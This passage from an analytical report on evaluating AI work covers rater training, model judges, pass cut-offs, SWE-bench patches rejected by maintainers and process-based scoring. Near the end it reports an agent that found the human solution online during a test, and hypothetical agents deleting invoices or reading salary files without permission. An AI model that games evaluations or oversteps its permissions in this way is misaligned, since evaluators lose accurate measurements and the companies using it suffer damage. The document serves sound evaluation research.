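A rating form can have a similar effect without any training. Baker and Dismukes noticed that airline forms often required written reasons for very high or very low grades but not for those in the middle, which makes a middling grade the easiest choice. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem by requiring reasons for every verdict.

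Training also has to match the rating format. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, raters agreed more closely when the two matched. Practice with a nine-point scale may therefore do little to prepare raters to choose between two deliverables.

### What raters can check in the time they have

Raters in GDPval spent far longer on each piece of work than evaluators for the Remote Labor Index did, even though the work in GDPval was much shorter.

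| Study | Average time to do the work | Average time to judge it | Judging as a share of doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 27% |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | 11.4 minutes | 0.7% |

The 109-minute figure comes from software that logged how long graders took the first time they graded a task, so it includes the time they spent reading the request and any reference files. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index were supposed to take at most 20 minutes, and less if they found a fatal flaw early.

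Evaluators can sometimes fail a project within a few minutes. Among the early AI deliverables, 17.6% had problems such as corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. If a client orders an eight-minute video and receives eight seconds, the evaluator can fail it without studying the animation. Passing a project takes longer because the evaluator has to rule out every serious flaw. The average evaluation time of 11.4 minutes comes from agents that failed at least 97% of projects, so it is weak evidence of how carefully evaluators examined work that seemed good. The researchers partly made up for this by auditing every pass.

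Short reviews become less reliable as AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a rater has 12 minutes to review a cash forecast containing 20 figures, and each figure takes three minutes to check against the accounts, so the rater can check four. If three of the 20 are wrong, a random selection of four includes at least one of them 51% of the time. If only one is wrong, the selection includes it 20% of the time. A single wrong figure may still be enough for a bank to reject the forecast, so a rater with the same 12 minutes misses a larger share of the unusable forecasts.

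A grader can spend 109 minutes grading without recalculating the totals or opening a reference file such as a lease. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks require at least one reference file, but Patwardhan and colleagues report only how long graders took, not which files they opened. Researchers could automatically log which files graders open and ask them to list the figures they checked.

Mertens and colleagues asked participants whether they had enough information and context to judge the answers accurately, and excluded those who said no. This removes people who know they can't judge the answers, but not those who feel confident because they don't realize what they're missing. Errors are easier to spot in this study's short text answers than in a spreadsheet, but a rater may still have to look up a regulation or redo a calculation.

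More thorough ratings, at 109 minutes each, would take about 110,000 hours for the study's 60,845 ratings, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. A faster option is to have experts examine a small random sample thoroughly and use it to estimate how often the quick ratings are wrong.

### Testing raters while they work

Attention checks show whether raters read the instructions, but not whether they would notice a wrong rent figure in a forecast. To test that, researchers can take a forecast that experts have checked thoroughly, make a copy with one serious error, and randomly give each rater one of the two versions. If raters accept both versions equally often, they are not detecting the error.

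The results can also be used to correct an acceptance rate. Let s be the share of sound deliverables that raters accept, f the share of flawed ones they accept, and A the acceptance rate in the study. The share of deliverables that are really sound is then

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

If raters accept 85% of sound deliverables and 35% of flawed ones, an observed acceptance rate of 60% means that only 50% of deliverables are sound. If they accept 45% of flawed ones, the figure is 37.5%. Researchers estimate how often raters accept flawed work by giving them deliverables with planted errors. If these errors are easier to spot than the ones AI systems really make, the estimate will be too low, and researchers will overstate the share of deliverables that are sound. They should therefore plant errors that experts have found in real AI work, in about the proportions in which they occur.

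Raters can also score the same deliverable twice, several weeks apart, without being told it is a repeat. Large differences between the two scores reveal a careless rater or an unclear scale, but small differences are less informative. For example, a rater who checks a lease summary without opening the lease will miss an incorrect rent both times.

A rater's standards may also drift. After months of reading polished AI forecasts, an accountant may expect more and give a 6 to work that once earned a 7. If newer AI systems are rated later in the study, this drift will hide some of their progress. To detect it, researchers can include a few deliverables with known expert scores in every batch and track each rater's average difference from those scores. They can also mix old and new systems' work in each batch, so a change in standards affects both.

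Drift in individual raters hardly matters in the study by Mertens and colleagues, where each person rated only one set of answers. It matters more for evaluators who work on a benchmark for months. Baker and Dismukes report that the US airline training program requires periodic checks of instructors' grading, but that nobody had established how quickly the effects of rater training fade.

### When the common standard is wrong

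Training raters to one standard can lead them to agree on wrong ratings. If the experts who set the practice scores overlook loan repayments, the raters will learn to overlook them too. Because the trained raters agree closely, their ratings would then look more trustworthy than those of untrained accountants, some of whom would have caught the error.

Baker and Dismukes accept that raters who agree may all be wrong, so they want training to aim at expert scores instead of consensus within a class. Raters who are all accurate will also agree with each other. This only works if the expert scores are right. Planted errors can test the experts as well as the raters, because whoever planted an error knows it is there. Written reasons help too, since an outside accountant can object to a specific claim more easily than to a bare score of 8.

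Neither of these can settle differences in what people want. One bank may insist on monthly figures while another accepts quarterly ones, and no expert score is correct for both. Training should therefore standardize judgments that have a checkable answer, such as whether the rent matches the lease, and let raters differ on the rest. The "reasonable client" standard in the Remote Labor Index combines both kinds of judgment. Mazeika and colleagues could test it by showing a sample of AI deliverables to people who regularly buy such work on Upwork, without training them, and comparing their verdicts with the evaluators'.

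## AI models as raters

Even well-trained experts are too slow for a study with thousands of tasks. GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) used 1,980 comparisons for each AI model. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, so grading one new model takes about a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore increasingly use **model judges**, AI models that rate the work of other AI models.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used such a judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* to grade answers to BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The rubrics contain 8,369 criteria, and seven models answered every question, so grading all the answers takes 58,583 yes-or-no verdicts. At a minute per verdict, a person would need almost 1,000 hours.

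### From the prompt to the score

One BusinessCaseBench question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its public offering, including the effect of a sharp fall in a currency. The answer becomes a score in five steps:

1. Software converts the case from PDF to text. The model under test receives the full text and the question, and answers once, without tools.
2. Another model turns the instructor's published solution into a rubric of equally weighted criteria.
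3. The judge, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the answer, the rubric, the instructor's solution and a summary of the case. Its prompt points out that some questions have no objectively correct answer.
4. The judge writes out its reasoning for each criterion, awards 0 or 1 point, and reports the total.
5. The researchers divide the total by the number of criteria and average the results over all questions. They also count how many answers meet every criterion.

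Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on average and met every criterion on 49.6% of the questions.

The judge doesn't receive the full case, so it can't check a quoted figure that appears in neither the summary nor the instructor's solution. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their grading doesn't check for false statements outside the checklist, so an answer can meet every criterion and still include an invented competitor.

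The count of complete answers is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A rubric has about 14 criteria on average. If the judge wrongly rejects, at random, 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer has a 25% chance of counting as incomplete, although its expected score falls by only two points.

Claude Fable 5, a much larger model, scored 88.0% and gave complete answers to 50.9% of the questions, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that the developer's focus on software engineering may explain the lack of progress. But a rubric derived from the instructor's solution gives no credit for analysis beyond it, so the benchmark may miss some improvements. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 achieved almost four times the highest rate published before July 2026.

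### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that compares an AI deliverable with a professional's, as their human experts do. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader is faster and cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by human experts.

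The five-point difference in agreement makes the grader look closer to the experts than it probably is. Even a perfect grader would disagree with an expert who had made a mistake. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a correct verdict, and graders make their mistakes independently. Two experts who are each correct with probability p then agree in p² + (1 − p)² of comparisons. For this to equal 70.8%, p must be 82%. A grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time is correct in 74% of comparisons, so it is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert. Taking the majority verdict of three experts would raise their accuracy to 92%. Running the automated grader three times would help much less if it tends to repeat its mistakes.

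The grader also can't handle 12 of the 220 tasks reliably. It has no internet access, can run only Python code, lacks some fonts, and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Three of the 12 tasks come from software developers. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation, so automated results for software developers depend on two. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the 12 tasks when they calculated the 65.7%, so that figure describes only tasks that suit the grader.

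The grader agreed less with the experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence of **self-preference**, the tendency of AI models to favor their own responses. Lower agreement alone doesn't establish self-preference, because the experts also agreed less with one another about stronger models, and because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader rated the work higher or lower than the experts did. A better test would compare win rates. For example, if the experts preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of comparisons and the grader preferred it in 50%, while both gave Claude the same win rate, self-preference would be a likely explanation.

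Results from BusinessCaseBench are more reassuring. Patel and colleagues had three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regrade the answers of a larger model from each company. All three judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, GPT-5.4 second and Gemini 3 Flash Preview third. The OpenAI and Google judges both placed a competitor's model first, so any self-preference was too weak to change the order.

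Patel and colleagues also report that the judges' average scores for the three models correlated at .999 or more. A high correlation is easy to get here because one of the models was clearly weaker than the other two. Even a judge that swapped the scores of the top two models would still correlate at .95 with the original scores. On individual questions, the correlation averaged about .61, and the judges ranked the models identically on only 35% of them.

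### When several judges make the same mistake

Using several model judges does not correct errors that they all share. If four judges overlook that a bakery's cash forecast omits loan repayments, a fifth that makes the same mistake will only make the wrong score look more certain.

Model judges are likely to share errors because their developers train them on much of the same text. Judges on a panel also often use the same rubric and converted files. If the conversion drops the second sheet of a spreadsheet, every judge will miss what was on it.

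Let V be the variance of one judge's error and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. The error in the average of k judges then has the variance

V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding judges reduces only the second term. The same average could come from a smaller panel of judges with independent errors, whose size would be

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Model judges on the panel | Equivalent number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = .3 | If ρ = .6 |
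|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If their errors correlate at .6, even a thousand AI judges provide less information than two independent ones. Human raters can share errors too, such as when buyers generally overlook wrong totals. But a study can recruit people with different training and experience, while there are only a few families of leading AI models.

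This limits what agreement between the judges in FinProBench can show. Wang and colleagues had judges from four model families (GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini) decide three times whether each document met each criterion, and the judges agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts. If the judges were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would be right about 94% of the time, and at least three of the four would be right on 98% of the criteria.

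Now suppose that the judges share a blind spot on a fifth of the criteria, and each gives the wrong verdict on those criteria 94% of the time. They still agree on 89.5% of the verdicts, but each is right only 77% of the time overall, and at least three of them are right on only 79% of the criteria. Any other statistic a researcher could calculate from how often the judges agree is also the same in both cases.

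Wang and colleagues checked for self-preference by recalculating the scores without judges from the same companies as the tested agents. The professionals' documents still came first, with an average of 74.0 instead of 73.7. Any favoritism toward a judge's own model family was at most about a tenth as large as the differences in strictness between judges. This is good evidence against self-preference, but not against an error that all four model families make, such as giving credit for a measure of risk without recalculating it. To find such errors, financial professionals would have to grade a sample of the documents.

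### How 96% approval can go with a correlation of .54

Patel and colleagues compared their automated judge with human graders. Three annotators experienced in grading business-school work each read the question and the instructor's solution, wrote their own rubric and used it to grade a model's answer before seeing the automated rubric and grading. On the ten answers that all three graded, they called 96% of the automated gradings acceptable or mainly acceptable. Yet the automated scores had a rank correlation of only .54 with the annotators' scores and were 6.4 percentage points higher on average.

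An invented example shows how both can happen:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's score | 78% | 82% | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| Judge's score | 90% | 87% | 94% | 88% | 98% |

The judge is 6.4 points more lenient on average, and the rank correlation is .50. An annotator could still consider all five scores acceptable, since a business case can reasonably be graded more strictly or more generously. Annotators can approve any score they find defensible, even if the judge ranks the answers in a different order than they do, which lowers the correlation.

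The annotators must have interpreted "acceptable" generously. Only 40% of the automated scores were within ten percentage points of the annotator's own, so they approved many that differed by more. But the annotators' scores were hardly closer to one another, with 46.7% of pairs within ten points. Noise in the annotators' scores also lowers the correlation. If one annotator's scores had a reliability of .52, as a supervisor's ratings did in the older estimate, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with them at only √.52 = .72.

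Under this design, the judge could not influence the annotators' own scores, but it could influence their opinion of its grading. They read the judge's reasons before giving that opinion, and those reasons may have persuaded them or merely sounded plausible. Researchers could test this by raising or lowering some of the automated scores by 15 points and changing the reasons to match. If annotators approved the altered gradings just as often, their approval would be almost no evidence that the judge is accurate.

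The sample of ten answers is also very small. The annotators rejected only one grading, and their own scores for that answer ranged from 0% to 100%. One rejection and 96% approval imply roughly 25 judgments, so the true rejection rate could be as high as 20%. The correlation of .54 is even less certain. If the ten pairs of scores are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.1 to .9.

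Patel and colleagues conclude that the automated scores are suitable for tracking relative progress, but do not claim that they match human scores exactly. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's 63.9% and GPT-5.4's 87.2% supports this use of the scores, because a somewhat lenient judge is unlikely to have created such a large difference. The evidence for relying on the judge's score for a particular answer is much weaker.

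### What psychologists required before using models for O\*NET

Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested model judges far more thoroughly in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*. They had to supply O\*NET with ratings of how much 21 personality traits, such as cooperation and attention to detail, help or hinder performance in each of 891 occupations. Although these ratings are of occupations rather than deliverables, the same tests would suit judges of AI work.

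To set a human standard, five researchers who study personality at work first rated 125 occupations from −3 to +3, after training and two rounds of discussion. Their averaged ratings had a mean reliability of .84. Eight trained O\*NET analysts rated the same occupations to provide a realistic human comparison for the models.

Putka and colleagues then compared 22 ways to produce the ratings automatically, some without any AI model. A statistical formula based on existing O\*NET data correlated with the experts' ratings at .71, about the same as an AI model whose prompt contained no examples. Adding expert-rated occupations to the prompt as examples raised the model's correlation to .77, and choosing the examples separately for each trait raised it to .82. The final method averaged the ratings from three runs of each of three models and reached .84, compared with .76 for the analysts.

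Some of this success came from occupations whose ratings were given to the models as examples in the prompts. When Putka and colleagues left out those occupations, the correlation fell to .80, still slightly above the analysts' .75.

The models' ratings had a reliability of .98, much higher than the experts' .84. If the two sets of ratings had differed only through random error, their correlation would have been about √(.98 × .84) = .91. The actual correlation was .80, which suggests that the models deviated from the experts in the same direction. More runs can't correct this. The .98 may also be inflated, because two of the three models were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

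Before calibration, the models were more lenient than the experts on all 21 traits. For initiative, the models' ratings averaged 1.71 and the experts' averaged 1.03. Putka and colleagues therefore transformed the models' ratings to match the average and spread of the experts' ratings for each trait. Afterward, 82% of the models' ratings were within half a point of the experts', although this figure comes from the occupations used for the calibration.

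Before publication, Fred Oswald, one of the five experts, also had to review all 18,711 ratings. He paid particular attention to 575 that Putka and colleagues had flagged because they differed by at least a point from the experts' ratings, differed greatly between models, or departed from earlier O\*NET data. He changed 249 ratings, all of them flagged. Where the models and the expert panel disagreed, he almost always sided with the models. Some of the gap between .80 and .91 may therefore reflect mistakes by the panel, though Oswald, like the business-school annotators, could already see the ratings he was judging.

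If all the models make the same error, flagging disagreements between them can't reveal it. Comparing their ratings with experts' ratings can reveal such errors, but expert ratings existed for only 125 occupations. Whenever a model becomes unavailable, Putka and colleagues require its replacement to rate the same 125 occupations from the same information, so that researchers can compare it with the experts and repeat the calibration.

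For AI work, the equivalent would be a permanent set of deliverables with expert scores. Researchers would have to keep adding work by new systems, since a judge that detects the obvious errors of a 2024 system may miss the subtler errors of a later one. They would also have to measure the judge's leniency separately for each system, because subtracting 6.4 points from every BusinessCaseBench score would correct the averages only if the judge were equally lenient toward all systems.

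### Where model judges are most useful

A model judge can apply the same rubric to every system, which removes the differences in strictness that arise when each deliverable has a different human rater. It can also read every page of every reference file. A human rater with 12 minutes may check only four of the 20 figures in a cash forecast, while a model judge with the right tools can compare all 20 with the accounts. Even an imperfect judge could save experts time by flagging possible errors for them to check. Researchers can also combine its ratings with human ones.

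These advantages matter less when people disagree about what to check. In Patel and colleagues' study, annotators who wrote their own rubrics used an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and two annotators' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. A model judge can apply any of these rubrics consistently, but that doesn't show which rubric best captures what makes an answer good.

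## When a verdict of "acceptable" misleads

In most studies, raters ultimately decide whether each deliverable passes, whether those raters are people or AI models. The resulting pass rate can be too high or too low even if every rater is careful.

A company might use an AI system to match suppliers' invoices with orders every Friday and produce a list of payments. A manager who approves one list knows that it looked right that week. The company also needs to know how often a list will be wrong over the next year, how much a wrong one could cost, and whether the system changed anything in the accounts while preparing the list.

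### One set of ratings, several success rates

In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, the acceptance rate is 60% with a cut-off of 7, 49.7% with a cut-off of 8, and 27% with a cut-off of 9. All three figures are correct, but they measure acceptance against different standards.

Readers can also mistake the label of a cut-off for a description of the work. "Minimally sufficient" is the lowest passing score, and 83% of the accepted answers in the July 2026 data scored higher. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026), which covered an earlier version of the study, described AI in its headline as mostly "still just 'minimally sufficient'".

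The passing standard matters less when nearly all work is good. For 2030, Mertens and colleagues project pass rates of 88% to 97% at the lowest standard and still 78% to 91% at the highest.

In GDPval, the cut-off is a professional's deliverable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate GPT-5's losses, 23% of the new ratings preferred its work after all, about 29% called it bad or catastrophic, and the other 48% or so called it acceptable but weaker. Together with GPT-5's win rate of 39%, these ratings imply several possible success rates for this 2025 model:

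| What counts as a success | Share of GPT-5's deliverables |
|---|---|
| The original grader preferred it to the professional's | 39% |
| The original grader or a re-rater preferred it | 53% |
| It won, or a re-rater considered it at least acceptable | 82% |
| No re-rater called it catastrophic | 98% |

The 82% is 39% + 0.71 × 61%. It is only an illustration, because it treats every comparison GPT-5 didn't win as a loss and assumes all its winning deliverables were usable.

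The choice between 39% and 82% greatly changes the estimated time savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if GPT-5 tries it first and an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the result. In their calculation, the expert then redoes all the work that didn't win, which makes the process only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert redoes only the unusable 18%, the average time falls from 404 minutes without AI to about 185, which is 2.2 times as fast.

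### How to set a cut-off

Test developers call the choice of a passing score "standard setting". In a well-known method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, experts imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. They estimate this candidate's chance of answering each question correctly, then add up the chances to get the passing score.

The method also works for a rubric. The table shows invented estimates for a payment list that a manager would only just accept.

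| Rubric item | Chance that a barely acceptable list meets it |
|---|---|
| No invoice appears twice | 1.00 |
| Every invoice matches an order | .95 |
| Disputed invoices are held back | .90 |
| Notes explain every exception | .65 |
| The list uses all early-payment discounts | .50 |
| Sum | 4.00 |

The cut-off would be four of the five items. A list that causes one invoice to be paid twice would pass if it met the other four items, although the experts consider that error unacceptable. Researchers should therefore make any item with an estimate of 1.00 a separate condition for passing.

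Experts will also disagree about the estimates. If one expert's sum is 3.4 and another's is 4.6, the cut-off is uncertain, and a study should report how much the acceptance rate changes between these values.

A simpler method for a nine-point scale is to have managers pick deliverables on the border between usable and unusable. Other raters then score these, and the median score becomes the cut-off. If the median were 7 for repair work and 6 for legal work, a fixed cut-off of 7 would be stricter for legal work. Mertens and colleagues instead wrote the cut-off into the scale's labels, so each rater had to decide where "minimally sufficient" begins.

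### What a yes-or-no verdict throws away

Turning scores into verdicts discards information about how good or bad the work is. Suppose one system's payment lists score 7 on six Fridays and 6 on four, and another's score 9 on six Fridays and 1 on four. With a cut-off of 7, both systems have an acceptance rate of 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 6 raises the first system's rate to 100%, and raising it to 8 reduces that rate to 0%. The second system's rate stays at 60% in both cases.

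The first system's failures need minor edits, while the second's are worthless. A company that pays without checking would be better off with the first system, but one that reviews every list might prefer the second, because a reviewer can spot a worthless list at a glance.

Verdicts also make some estimates less precise. Suppose we want to estimate a linear relationship, such as that between quality and task length. If scores follow a bell curve and 60% of them pass, the verdicts give about as much information as 62% of the original scores would. For the 60,845 ratings in the study by Mertens and colleagues, that would be like discarding about 23,000. This is a rough estimate, because the study's scores cluster at 9 instead of following a bell curve. With so many ratings, the loss of precision does little harm.

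A cut-off can also make steady progress look sudden or invisible. If a system's typical score rises from 3 to 5, its acceptance rate may barely change, while a rise from 6 to 8 can turn most of its failures into successes. Mertens and colleagues mention research suggesting that some apparent jumps in AI abilities come partly from such cut-offs.

### What wrong verdicts do to the rate

Let Se, or sensitivity, be the chance that a rater accepts work that deserves to pass. Let Sp, or specificity, be the chance that a rater rejects work that does not. If a share p of the work deserves to pass, correctly accepted work makes up Se × p of all deliverables, and wrongly accepted work makes up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The observed acceptance rate is therefore

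A = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Researchers reverse this relationship when they use planted errors to correct an acceptance rate. The table shows its effect for raters who accept 90% of good work and reject 70% of bad work.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The observed rate changes by only 0.6 percentage points for every point of change in the true rate (sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.6), so two systems with true rates of 20% and 80% appear 36 points apart instead of 60.

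The same errors make progress over time look smaller than it is. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models' acceptance rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. With the error rates in the table, the real increase would be 13 to 17 points a year.

These raters would also never accept more than 90% of any system's work. A projected acceptance rate of 97% is therefore possible only if raters accept at least 97% of good work, or accept enough bad work to offset the good work they reject.

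### Could wrong verdicts hide the effect of task length?

Wrong verdicts might also help explain why the slope for task length is only −0.27 in Mertens and colleagues' study, compared with −1.08 in the earlier study of research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a deliverable may be an imperfect measure of how well a system did the task, but they think this noise is unlikely to bias their estimates much.

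That would be right if they had fitted a straight line to the nine-point scores, since random errors in the scores would not change its slope on average. With yes-or-no verdicts, errors do flatten the curve. If Se and Sp are the same for tasks of every length, the slope near the average task is

observed slope = true slope × (Se + Sp − 1) × p(1 − p) / [A(1 − A)]

Suppose graders accept 90% of acceptable work (Se = .9) and reject 70% of unacceptable work (Sp = .7). If they rate 60% of all work acceptable, the true rate p is 50% and the observed slope is 0.625 times the true slope. An observed slope of −0.27 would then mean a true slope of −0.43. An error rate of about 18% of verdicts, which GDPval's agreement figure suggests if there are no ties, would give a similar true slope of −0.45.

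To turn −1.08 into −0.27, errors would have to multiply the slope by 0.25. Several combinations would do this while keeping the acceptance rate at 60%:

| Answers that deserve to pass | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 53% | 45% |
| 50% | 72% | 48% | 38% |
| 90% | 67% | 0% | 30% |

At least 30% of all verdicts would have to be wrong. That seems high, though nobody has measured these raters' error rate. If errors are equally common at every length, they could plausibly hide a slope almost twice as steep as the published one, but probably not one four times as steep.

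The conclusion is less secure if raters miss more faults in answers to longer tasks. Because of the 700-word limit, an answer to a 25-hour task can be as short as an answer to a 30-minute one, but noticing what the answer to the longer task leaves out may take much more knowledge. The figures below are invented, but they would produce almost exactly the acceptance rates on the study's fitted curve.

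| | 30-minute task | 25-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that deserve to pass | 70% | 30% |
| Good answers accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Bad answers accepted | 30% | 43% |
| Observed acceptance rate | 65% | 54% |

The true slope here is −1.0, close to that of the earlier study. Raters would only have to accept bad answers to long tasks moderately more often than bad answers to short ones. Mertens and colleagues' test of errors in the time estimates doesn't rule this out. Planting the same kinds of error in answers to short and long tasks would show whether raters miss more of them when the task is long.

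### Code that passes its tests but not its review

Software developers can compare a quick verdict with a more thorough one on the same work. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, an AI agent submits a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the code, must also agree to merge it.

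For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI patches without telling them who had written each one. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

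To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

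METR used 68% as its estimate of Se and assumed that maintainers never accept bad patches. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the adjusted rate would be (.34 − .10)/(.68 − .10) = 41% instead of 50%. The estimate of Se is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% margin of error runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate anywhere from 63% down to 43%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

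The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so the difference between them may come from the projects' standards or from the two maintainers themselves.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor code quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of poor code quality. The task was to create one function to send all of a program's warning messages. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same place. The program's output was correct, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, and the rest will still go to the old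 one.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, treats some faults as blockers that fail a patch and others as minor flaws that only lower its score. Its developers also test the grading by writing a deliberately lazy solution, which should fail, and an unusual but valid one, which should pass. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, at 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

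The choice of grader also strongly affects estimates of how long a task AI can handle. According to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if its work is graded by tests, but only on tasks that take about 8 minutes if it is graded by maintainers. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between tests and maintainers is growing.

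According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flaws in the tests now limit the benchmark's value for measuring leading models. Contamination means a model may have seen the solutions during training.

A rejected patch can still save a developer time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. But they estimated that the four patches that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of these tasks from scratch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

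### Rare disasters and hidden conduct

An acceptance rate counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous medical recommendation as one failure each. About 3% of GPT-5's losses in GDPval were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. These made up about 1.8% of all its deliverables.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of savings ignore the cost of such mistakes, which could be large. Their average task costs $361 when a professional does it. If a company used GPT-5's work without reviewing it and saved that amount on each of the 82% of deliverables that were usable, it would save an average of $296 per deliverable. With one catastrophe in 55 deliverables, a rough calculation suggests that an average cost of about $16,000 per catastrophe would cancel the savings. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, though a bad marketing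 slogan rarely will.

Studies can easily miss rare errors. If a payment list sends money to the wrong account once in 200 runs, researchers need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. They also need a rater who checks the account numbers. The 1.8% leaves out any catastrophic errors that graders overlooked in GPT-5's wins, because Patwardhan and colleagues asked about severity only for its losses.

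Some faults can't be seen in the deliverable. The AI system might produce a correct payment list but also delete a disputed invoice from the accounts, or open salary files it had no reason to read. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution on the internet. METR discovered this by examining the agent's actions, and excluded those runs.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rates the process as well as the result. It gives AI agents 320 tasks in simulated workspaces with services such as email and a calendar. An agent that takes a seriously unsafe action, such as deleting data without permission, scores zero on that task, however good its result. An AI model also rates each step on whether it serves the goal, avoids wasted effort, uses the available information and checks results. To pass, a run must reach a minimum score for both the result and the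 process.

Wu and colleagues call runs with a good result but a poor process "lucky passes", and put the share that their combined standard filters out at 21.2%. In one such run, the agent got a perfect task score after a long series of irrelevant searches.

A company may not care about such a detour if the result is correct and the cost is low, but it will care about a deleted invoice even if the payment list is perfect. Wasted effort and harmful conduct should therefore get separate verdicts. Wu and colleagues also argue that lucky passes are less likely to happen again. They ran each task three times, so they could test this by checking whether a poor process in one successful run predicts failure in the next.

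### One good run

Psychologists have long distinguished what people can do from what they usually do, which Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) called "maximum performance" and "typical performance". *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) explains that people show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. On an ordinary day, they decide for themselves how hard to work. A supermarket cashier who scans very quickly during a five-minute test may therefore be slow over a month.

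Klehe and Anderson tested the theory by having 138 people look up prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes. Under maximum-performance conditions, participants put in more effort. Their results then correlated more strongly with their knowledge and skill, and less strongly with their effort.

This explanation depends on human motivation, so it may not apply to AI systems. But an AI system's best work can also differ greatly from its usual work, and researchers often test systems under favorable conditions. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 made four attempts at each task and an AI judge chose the best. In another, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse with these prompts, which are probably closer to what a busy manager would write.

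Wu and colleagues' three runs per task show how much consistency can matter. The table gives their results for two models on the 229 tasks that did not involve images or video.

| Model | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Passed once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 46.7% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 51.1% | 20.5% |

A company that can check results and try again may prefer Opus 4.7, while one that uses the first result without checking will probably prefer Opus 4.8.

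An acceptance rate of 60% could mean that a system always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it has a 60% chance of success on every task. In the first case, a company could safely hand over that 60% of tasks once it knew which ones they were. In the second, it couldn't rely on the system for any task. The study by Mertens and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because raters saw only one answer from a model to a given task instance.

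Even a small chance of failure adds up when a system repeats a task. If each Friday's payment list has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 50 lists in a row are right is 36%.

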